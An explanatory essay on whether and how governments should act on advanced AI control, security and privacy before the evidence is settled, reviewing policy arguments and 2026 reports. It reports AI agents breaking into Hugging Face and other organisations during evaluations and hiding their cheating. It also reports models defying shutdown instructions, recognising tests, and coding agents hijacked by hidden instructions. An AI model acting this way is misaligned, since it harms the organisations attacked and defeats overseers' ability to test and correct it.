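# Should governments engage with the control, security and privacy of advanced AI before the answers are settled, and how can experts advise them?

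## What does it mean to engage before the answers are settled?

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors, which many laws call "frontier AI". A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, from writing software to answering chemistry questions, whereas earlier AI systems usually handled one. Developers build such a system by running very large amounts of data through a network of simple processing units, while an algorithm adjusts the connections between the units to improve the outputs. They do not write the system's rules themselves, and even they understand its inner workings poorly. Developers now also sell AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

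Governments have to decide what to do about advanced AI while researchers still disagree about how to keep it under human control, how to secure it and how it affects privacy. Early engagement is anything a government deliberately does about a technology, from studying it to banning it, that begins before anyone has firmly established the technology's effects or how to remedy them.

Two scientific assessments from 2026 show what researchers know and where they are guessing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN panel, issued a preliminary report in July. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

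### Control, security and privacy

Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. In the extreme failure, which Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. How likely this is, and how soon it could happen, is an open question. Based on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The evidence on risks that depend on future capabilities consists largely of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument, so informed people can reasonably disagree about them.

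There is much less dispute about how well current remedies work. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under control. The UN panel finds no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and reports laboratory cases of systems violating safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Both assessments add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so passing a safety test is weaker evidence than it once was.

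Security means protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, and protecting everyone else from attacks made with or by those systems. Theft matters mainly because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Experts largely agree that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can remove safeguards from these models more easily than from models that stay on the developer's own machines.

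It is still unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The same skill can be used to find a software flaw in order to patch it or exploit it. The UN panel reports that advanced models helped raise the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. This probably helped defenders in Firefox's case. Anyone with a comparable model could have found the same flaws, but developers had restricted access to the strongest such models. So the answer depends partly on who gets a capability first.

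Privacy is people's claim to limit how others collect data about them, train models on it, draw inferences from it and disclose it. The UN panel, whose report represents a broad consensus of its members, holds that AI encourages developers and users to gather and reuse ever more data, and that it lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations. But the panel says it remains difficult to verify whether a particular model has memorised sensitive data and will leak it. The expert record is also thinner on privacy than on control or security. Bengio and colleagues covered privacy in the 2025 edition of their report but left it out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

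These aims can conflict. A hospital that runs a model with published weights can protect privacy by keeping patients' records on its own computers, but publishing the weights weakens security because the developer can neither see nor stop misuse elsewhere. Monitoring a model's behaviour after release helps people keep control of it, but this requires analysing what users do with it, and the UN panel notes that developers have no common standard for doing so in a way that preserves privacy. A government that resolves to "make AI safe" still has to decide what to do when improving one of these makes another worse.

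### Six degrees of engagement

Government engagement comes in degrees, which run roughly in order of force:

| Degree | What the government does | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Pays for research or commissions an assessment | Nothing |
| Convening | Brings developers, scientists and other governments together, and may ask for promises | Nothing, beyond keeping its word |
| Disclosure duties | Orders developers to publish safety plans or report incidents | Tell the government or the public |
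| Government testing | Examines models itself | Give access, by agreement or by law |
| Binding safety duties | Sets conditions on how developers build, guard or release a model | Meet the conditions or face a penalty |
| Prohibition | Forbids a use, a kind of system or a line of development | Stop |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is an example of engaging through study. The UN timed it to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, an example of engaging through convening.

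The table's ranking is only rough, because testing can be voluntary or compulsory. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a 30-day window for US security agencies to examine the AI models most capable in cyber operations before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies take part by choice and that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a model. A legal duty to report incidents binds a company more tightly than this kind of voluntary testing. Testing still ranks above disclosure because it frees the government from relying on the developer's own account. The UN panel observes that, at present, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If the tester can also stop a release, testing becomes a binding safety duty.

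Concern about a harm also does not determine which degree of engagement fits it. The UN panel documents grave harms to children from AI chatbots, yet it argues against banning all access for minors because a ban would cut off useful applications in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. It prefers legal incentives for companies to build safer systems.

Suppose a minister reads in the same report that attackers got widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documentation or code repositories. She wants to act early. She could fund a study that repeats the attacks. She could call in the agents' makers to ask what they plan to do, or require them to publish their agents' failure rates. She could have a state laboratory attack each new agent before release, forbid the sale of agents that fail too often, or ban agents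 from the computers that run power stations. All of these count as acting early. Two of her advisers may strongly disagree about the ban, because one thinks the danger is intolerable and the other expects a fix within months, but both may readily support the study.

People who call for quick action often don't say how much governments should do. At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was worried about AI advancing without shared rules, but a government could follow that advice either by opening a laboratory or by outlawing a product.

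### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of timing is older than advanced AI. Its best-known statement is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society. Croy (1996) lays out the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. Early on, they can change the technology but do not know what to change, and by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it. His example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have altered the design, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or lead in petrol. Seventy years later the problems were obvious, but hardly anything about the car was easy to alter.

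Thinking harder at the start does not remove the difficulty. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing shape, and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. The same process makes the technology harder to change, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on it, so anyone who wants to change it must change them too.

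Many attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better forecasts. Collingridge thought these attempts hopeless, because someone who decides early about a new technology does not know the odds and cannot even list all the possible outcomes. He tried instead to reduce the cost of changing course late, by preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A mistake in such a decision "can be discovered quickly and cheaply", does little damage in the meantime and costs little to undo.

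Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his thinking, which is more practical than its reputation suggests. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open so that society does not depend on one. He also wanted a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate that cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. Many small units are easier to correct than a few huge ones. In cases including nuclear power and the US space shuttle, he found that the signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

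By these criteria, advanced AI is a mixed case. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can change it within days. The industry around the model is much harder to change. The UN panel reports that five large cloud companies are projected to make $770 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, and that a single firm holds 80% or more of the world market at each of several steps in the chip supply chain. Releasing model weights is the least flexible step, because no later decision can reverse it.

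Croy objects to this remedy because ease of correction costs money, especially for monitoring, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have budgeted for monitoring it. And even if mistakes are certain to occur, they may not be bad enough to justify the expense. Croy thinks that knowledge arrives by degrees, and that a society should make sure some, but not necessarily all, of the options it develops are easy to correct.

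This objection is weaker for AI harms that people already know to watch for, such as hijacked agents and leaked personal data. Loss of control is different because, by definition, there is no clear way back from it. Collingridge's advice therefore applies to the decisions that come before it, such as how much autonomy to give an agent and whether someone can still withdraw that autonomy.

### The evidence dilemma

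Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in AI and call it the evidence dilemma. AI systems quickly become more capable, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The UN panel similarly says that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists "it might be too late to make them". The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. A careful two-year study of such systems would describe models that the industry had long since replaced.

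The AI version of Collingridge's dilemma differs from the original in two ways that matter for policy. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched. Bengio and colleagues add that regulations can too, so a government that rushes may end up with a bad rule it cannot easily remove. Collingridge also said that controlling a technology late would be expensive and slow, whereas the UN panel says it may be impossible.

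Waiting may also fail to produce the evidence. The car's pollution became evident over time because anyone could eventually see and smell the exhaust. With advanced AI, developers hold much of the relevant information privately, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so someone has to seek out the evidence. Study, disclosure duties and government testing can all help. The dilemma applies much less to these measures than to binding safety duties and prohibitions, which need evidence to justify them. The UN panel judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", after describing harder tests, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring after release. It does not prescribe a policy, and neither do Bengio and colleagues.

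### Where the main governments stand in December 2026

The US federal government relies on convening and voluntary testing. It finalised a framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on 3 December, and that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. US states impose legal requirements. Tam, in *United States*, lists disclosure duties in force in California, similar legislation that takes effect in New York in January 2027, and yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028. Congress has not passed any of its bills for binding safety duties. Lau, Frame and colleagues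 (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are promising investigations of AI companies. The European Union's AI Act goes further, combining disclosure duties, binding safety duties and some prohibitions. The United Kingdom works mainly through study and testing at its AI Security Institute. China imposes binding rules on AI services at home and takes part in international study, for example by nominating advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*.

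## Why might a government act before the evidence is in?

A government facing the evidence dilemma still has to choose which mistake to risk. There are four main arguments for acting before the evidence is in. They rest on different premises and justify different degrees of engagement, so a government could reject one and still accept another.

### Some developments cannot be undone

1. Governments may one day conclude that they have to restrain AI development.
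2. Some developments would remove their ability to do so, and nobody could reverse them.
3. Nobody can recognise in advance the point at which such a development has gone too far.
4. Measures that preserve the ability cost little today.

Therefore governments should take those measures now, even if they never use the ability.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes this argument most fully. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraining AI development, and this may influence his judgements about what is dangerous and what is cheap.

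Barnett starts with what restraint would require. States would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, limit research that lets people train equally capable models with less computation, and inspect one another. People could go on using existing models unless these were "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that term broadly to include models that could cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify into either kind.

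The plan targets training because training is much easier to restrain than use. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Inspectors would have to watch a limited number of large sites to stop training, but small clusters everywhere to stop people using a finished model. Even an honest developer could not prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy of a model, because the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett adds that the contrast between training and use reflects current methods. Developers can already make models more capable by running them for longer on each problem, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

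He then sorts 15 ways of losing the option into four groups and rates how reversible each one is:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips | Existing chips spread out of sight; chip production spreads to more places | |
| Training thresholds stop working | | Developers train one model across many small sites; limits on research fail | Better algorithms need less computation; a new and much cheaper method appears |
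| Dangerous models exist | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can run without people gets out |
| Restraint becomes politically impossible | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; states will not enforce the rules | Society depends on AI; geopolitics changes, for example through a war between the US and China | |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he describes no procedure for reaching them. In the table, he rates the spread of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but in the text he writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

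Better algorithms may be the hardest of these to stop, because they can erode a threshold even if nobody breaks a rule or releases a model. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. At the fast end, it would take about 28 in two years, few enough to escape most inspectors.

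Governments can recognise some points of no return in advance. Publishing a model's weights, for example, happens on a particular date, and a government that knows about it beforehand knows that it will be permanent, even if it is unsure how dangerous the model is. Governments can also see chips spreading and algorithms improving, but nobody knows how much of either would pass a point of no return.

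In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The UN panel published a brief on the incident in September. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the agents, so this warning came in time, but the next one may be harder to spot. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the agents concealed attempts to cheat, and that the panel worries about agents becoming better at hiding what they do. Although the incident warned governments of danger, it gave them no information about whether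 they were losing the means to respond, such as how many untracked chips exist.

The claim that nobody can recognise the point of no return also creates a logical problem. If it is true, nobody can be sure that the point still lies ahead, and a government would have as much reason to give up as to hurry. Barnett avoids this by pointing out that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, which anyone can check now. But this means that governments can partly observe whether the option is still open. His argument works with the weaker premise that governments can see which way they are moving but not how close they are to the point of no return. That premise supports starting cheap measures early, but it doesn't establish when to start expensive ones.

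It is also open to dispute whether Barnett's measures would impose only a small burden. Requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, paying for research on chip monitoring, and exchanging information with rivals would impose little. But Barnett also wants states to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead, and to keep chip production concentrated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats concentration as a danger in itself, because it could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Barnett answers that renting still gives people broad access. The panel's second brief partly supports him. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), it found that countries can adapt modest-cost language models using open models, rented computing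 power and local data. Still, a country that rents depends on an owner who can cut it off, and some governments would find that dependence a significant burden.

### Early choices set

1. People make many of a technology's basic design choices while it is young.
2. Investment, habits and other systems then build up around those choices and make them costly to change.
3. Companies acting alone will make some choices that are bad for the public.

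Therefore a government that wants to influence those choices should take part while they are still open.

This turns Collingridge's point about entrenchment into a reason to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, illustrates it with the internet. The internet's designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976, academics were publishing on weak computer security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but policymakers did not address the underlying weaknesses, which carried over into commercial networks.

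Investment in AI and public dependence on it are growing quickly. Barnett notes that companies are paying for data centres on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving. The UN panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. The internet took about 15 years after the web arrived to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. As businesses, armed forces and private users rely more on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more visible.

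The early decisions that left the internet insecure also made it enormously useful, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. An official who had insisted on strict security in 1976 might have protected the network but made it less useful. This is a good reason for governments not to choose the design themselves, but a weaker reason for them to stay out altogether, because they can still pay someone to study which flaws would be hard to fix later, while the design can still be changed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend early risk assessment of this kind. They also point out that when governments stay out, the state still gets involved through the courts, which apply older laws one case at a time, as they did with Morris.

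The growing resistance to a halt on training may come more from investors than from a public that depends on AI. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing systems that are not catastrophically dangerous. A user who relies on a chatbot loses nothing today if developers stop training larger ones, but an investor who has paid for the next generation could lose a great deal. Barnett also grants that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI, which would make restraint easier with time.

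### Competent institutions take years to build

1. To judge whether an advanced model is dangerous, a government needs staff who can test it and access to the model.
2. Building that capacity takes longer than the warning a government is likely to get.

Therefore it has to start building before it has evidence of serious harm.

The UN panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Most governments in advanced economies also have too few technical staff to understand rapid change and adapt their rules to it. According to the UN's trade and development body, which the panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

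These findings show that the capacity is missing, but not how long it takes to create. The argument about timing rests on general experience with hiring scarce specialists and on the speed of the technology. Suppose a new agency needs three years to recruit its staff, equip them and negotiate access. If task lengths keep doubling at the rate the UN panel cites, by the time the agency is ready, leading systems will handle software tasks 35 to 500 times as long as those they could handle when the government founded it.

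Not every country may need its own laboratory for testing advanced AI. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and nearly two hundred national laboratories would compete for the same few experts and repeat one another's tests. Xinhua reports the panel's view that countries can benefit from narrower systems, and that they should choose technology to fit the problem. A poor country with failing harvests, for example, may have more urgent work for its computer scientists than testing general-purpose models.

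But people in a country that does not build advanced models still use them, and foreign testers may miss what goes wrong there. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN innovation network's notice about the same brief, says that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital material. In a Tigrinya example from the panel's July report, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Between 7 and 9 million people speak Tigrinya in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Catching that error requires someone who speaks the language but does not require a large laboratory. The panel suggests that governments share the more expensive work through regional institutes. For most countries, then, the argument supports a small team with local knowledge and a share in a larger institution. If the feared harms never come,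 the country has spent some money on salaries and still has people who understand the technology.

### Evidence does not arrive by itself

1. Good decisions about AI require evidence about its risks.
2. Those best placed to produce the evidence often have reasons not to look for it or not to share it.
3. Governments can get more of it through rules that cost developers relatively little.

Therefore a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt those rules, and not a reason to postpone them.

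In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a government can have good reason to act before the evidence is in. They were answering politicians and researchers who wanted strong evidence before governments regulated AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to that standard in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it alone will keep overlooking the same risks.

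Part of the bias comes from what companies disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. Another part comes from what is easy to measure. Researchers can easily catch a model making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but the subtler associations that remain are harder to detect. Many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly track how capable it is. New kinds of failure also leave no record before they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

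Casper and colleagues also look at who does the research. AI researchers are mostly men, mostly English-speaking and wealthier than most people, and Western work on fairness can miss divisions such as caste in India. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they stressed technical performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies. All this makes it likely that researchers have studied the benefits of AI more thoroughly than its harms, though it doesn't prove that any particular finding is wrong.

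Casper and colleagues compare the debate over AI regulation with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries facing regulation funded research that cast doubt on the harm and then called for more study. They place quotations from those debates beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence."

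Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, because an honest sceptic would say much the same thing. The comparison also draws on cases in which the alarm proved justified, and a collection of false alarms could make the demand for evidence look wise. Bommasani and colleagues, who use the same two industries, say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share those motives. They report that tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty after their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. They also report that energy companies had funded climate research by the late 1960s, and that a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute connected carbon dioxide with rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In both industries the evidence existed but the public lacked access to it, which is a strong argument for disclosure duties. These cases are less helpful on loss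 of control, where developers may not have the answer either.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a use. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to keep records. Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive regulation, they argue, but it strengthens the case for process regulation. They propose 15 measures, among them:

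- a public institute that studies risks and evaluates systems;
- registration of the most advanced models, whether or not the developer releases them;
- risk assessments by the developer and by independent outsiders;
- records of security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures;
- monitoring after release, and prompt reports of serious incidents;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- a power for courts to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors.

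Critics could object that this burdens developers. Casper and colleagues reply that large companies have already promised to do the most demanding items, and that registering a model by mistake means only some extra paperwork. Their reply is convincing for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which take staff and time that a small developer may not have. A government would therefore need to decide carefully which companies to require them from.

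A more serious worry is that the rules could produce documents that reveal little about the risks. Lawyers already advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent can use the document in court, so a company that has to report its risks may describe them vaguely. Casper and colleagues propose giving regulators the full documents, publishing redacted versions, and letting courts compare them across companies. A company whose records were much less detailed than its competitors' would then look negligent. This requires someone in the government or the courts who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one, so disclosure duties are much less useful in a country where neither has technical staff.

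The two sides of this dispute have since moved closer. Casper and colleagues had singled out an article in which lead author Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for a "high evidentiary standard" for highly committal policy. They also criticised five of the 17 for not disclosing industry ties. Bommasani and four of his co-authors then worked on the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence, such as transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

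In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also take a broad view of evidence. They count observed harms, comparisons with earlier technologies, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it could cause extensive harm.

The nuclear example shows that a prediction can be evidence, but it makes predictions about AI look more reliable than they are. Physicists could calculate an explosion from well-tested theory, and researchers could later check the oil companies' climate projections against measured temperatures. There is no comparable theory of how a more capable AI system will behave, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science as immature. They report that some experts think the most serious risks are decades away, while others expect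 harm to society within months. A government should count projections as evidence, but give more weight to those that rest on repeated tests than to those that rest on expert opinion.

### The maximin argument

All four arguments require a government to weigh how bad the possible outcomes are against how likely they are. The maximin rule tries to do without the likelihoods. Under this rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024) applies it to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He argues that when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, governments may regulate without waiting for better numbers.

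Some invented figures show how the rule works:

| | Advanced AI proves dangerous | Advanced AI proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | −50 | −10 |
| Wait | −1,000 | 0 |

Maximin favours restriction because the worst result of restricting is −50 and the worst result of waiting is −1,000. A government that weighed each outcome by its probability would restrict only if it thought the chance of danger was above about 1%. A government using maximin would restrict even if it thought that chance was one in a billion.

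This is also the rule's weakness. Almost any new technology could lead to a catastrophe in some imaginable scenario, so a strict maximin rule would forbid almost anything. It could also forbid restricting AI. Suppose that restricting AI delayed a vaccine during a terrible pandemic, and that this outcome scored −1,200. Maximin would then favour waiting, however improbable the pandemic, so the result depends on which side can imagine the worse disaster.

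Tokson uses the word "nontrivial" to prevent this by excluding far-fetched catastrophes. But to decide whether a risk is nontrivial, a government needs at least a rough idea of its probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one has one for human extinction through AI, because there are no past events to calibrate an estimate against. Tokson answers that forecasters can divide the scenario into parts that have precedents: AI becomes more capable than people, it pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and a more capable species drives out a weaker one. They can then estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

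If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, multiplying them still leaves a wide range, from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. These experts may be wrong, but widespread concern among people who know the technology is a reasonable ground for a government to treat the risk as more than far-fetched, even without a precise figure.

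With that threshold in place, maximin is most useful for choosing among mild measures. Funding research or requiring incident reports would not obviously cause a catastrophe, and either could make the worst outcome less likely or less severe. A prohibition may cause serious losses, so before using maximin to justify one, a government would have to work out which disasters are realistic with the prohibition and without it.

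## Why might a government do better to wait?

People who advise governments to wait object mainly to binding safety duties and prohibitions, and rarely to research or to a state laboratory that tests models. Those duties and prohibitions are also the hardest measures to justify with the arguments for early action. A government can delay them until it knows more and still spend heavily on study.

### Lawmakers may pick the wrong target

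A law on advanced AI has to specify which models it covers. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so lawmakers have mostly relied on a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations (such as multiplications) used in training above which a legal duty applies. Engineers estimate this number for a language model by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the network by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, times six. A model with 400 billion adjustable values and 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold but below the one American lawmakers have favoured.

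| Measure | Threshold in operations | Duties for developers above it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | In force |
| President Biden's executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report training runs and safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and later also $100 million in computing costs | Submit safety plans; take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

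Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* why training computation seemed a good proxy for danger. Researchers had found that a model's errors fall at a fairly predictable rate as developers add data and computation, so a regulator could roughly forecast a model's capabilities from those inputs. The largest training runs also needed scarce chips and a lot of money, so a computation threshold would cover a few rich companies and spare everyone else the paperwork.

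Training compute was always a rough proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had found models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering it. It beat other leading models at mathematics and programming, but not because of a much larger training run. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many leading models in those subjects, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. What such a model can do depends partly on how long its user pays for it to reason, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

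Better algorithms also weaken the threshold. Even at the slow end of Barnett's estimates, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ about two years from now.

It is also getting harder to say what counts as training. Should a developer count the computation from a failed run that had to be restarted, or the computation another model used to write the training data? If a model above the threshold designs a more efficient one that falls below it, does the law cover the new one? Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but that different states would answer them differently and companies would look for the answers that kept them below the threshold. A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because ordinary models cross it as computing gets cheaper, and a regulator with few technical staff then has to spend time on them.

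These are good objections to one way of choosing whom to regulate, but they don't show that governments shouldn't regulate at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research. This would cover five to ten firms in the United States, including any small but dangerous models they made, but it would miss a small company that reached the same capability cheaply. The EU's law offers another partial remedy by letting the European Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold.

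Even so, waiting would have helped here. A legislature that chose training computation as its target in mid-2024 would have done so just before the industry changed direction, and would have needed a quick way to update that target.

The wording of a rule can become outdated as quickly as the numbers in it. China issued rules on "deep synthesis" services on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They required providers to label synthetic content and tell users about it. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, describes how the public adopted the technology under another name, "generative AI", and on a scale the rules were not designed for. By July 2023 China had issued new rules that used that term. Caputo sees a similar weakness in the EU's law, which refers to "models" even though agents and other systems built from several parts may now be a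 larger source of risk.

The Chinese case is weaker evidence for waiting than it first appears. The requirement to label synthetic content still made sense after ChatGPT, and the authorities revised their approach in less than eight months. By Collingridge's standard, this mistake was easy to correct. It would have been harder to correct in a democracy where a bill takes years to pass.

### Later rules may be better rules

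In 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, the American policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a post on his blog Hyperdimensional, that the whole bill was premature. If models did become dangerous, he wrote, lawmakers could use the evidence to decide which risks to address and write a more precise law. The evidence would also prompt action from the federal government, which he thought was better placed than a state to regulate advanced AI. He also expected many promising technologies in the coming decade, and did not want the bill to set a precedent for regulating them because of harms that nobody had yet seen.

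The usual answer is that by then it would be too late. Ball replied that this answer makes sense only to someone who believes three things at once:

- AI models will go from almost harmless to catastrophic in one leap.
- Those models will be out of control, because someone publishes them, guards them badly or builds them with malicious intent.
- Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

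Ball found the leap fairly believable but thought it very unlikely that all three beliefs were true. If each had a 30% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 3%. But they are probably not independent, because a sudden leap would surprise both developers and officials. If a leap raised the chance of each of the other two to 60%, the combined chance would be about 11%. Either figure might justify a law that imposes little burden and is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Ball noted that SB 1047 would not have applied to any model then available to the public, so at least its immediate burden would have been small.

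The events of 2026 support part of his argument. There was a stage between harmless and catastrophic, in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems and people stopped them and learned from the break-ins. Governments also paid attention. The White House arranged voluntary testing and then an accord with six companies.

Ball was less accurate about how well companies would control their own models. He expected leading developers to notice misuse quickly, and wrote that he would be surprised if Anthropic were less careful than OpenAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and found that its models had compromised three organisations. Ball had been thinking of misuse by customers, whom a developer can watch and cut off, but in these cases the models did the damage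 during the developers' own tests. The evidence moved the federal government to act, but it had not produced the better-written law by December 2026.

Ball also pointed out that the government can move fast in an emergency. It imposed sweeping controls within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, and in an extreme case it could seize AI companies' computers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. This suggests that waiting would not leave the country helpless. But Ball also wrote that the government tends to lash out when threatened, so people who dislike heavy regulation have some reason to want a moderate law in place before an emergency.

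Ball's position has since shifted. In their 2025 paper, he and Ramakrishnan seriously considered a law that would apply before anyone had demonstrated the danger. They wrote that its main task, at least for now, would be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, and they took no position on how strict it should be. This is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend. But Ball was still not enthusiastic about regulation. After five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, he told 80,000 Hours that he feared locking society into a bad arrangement.

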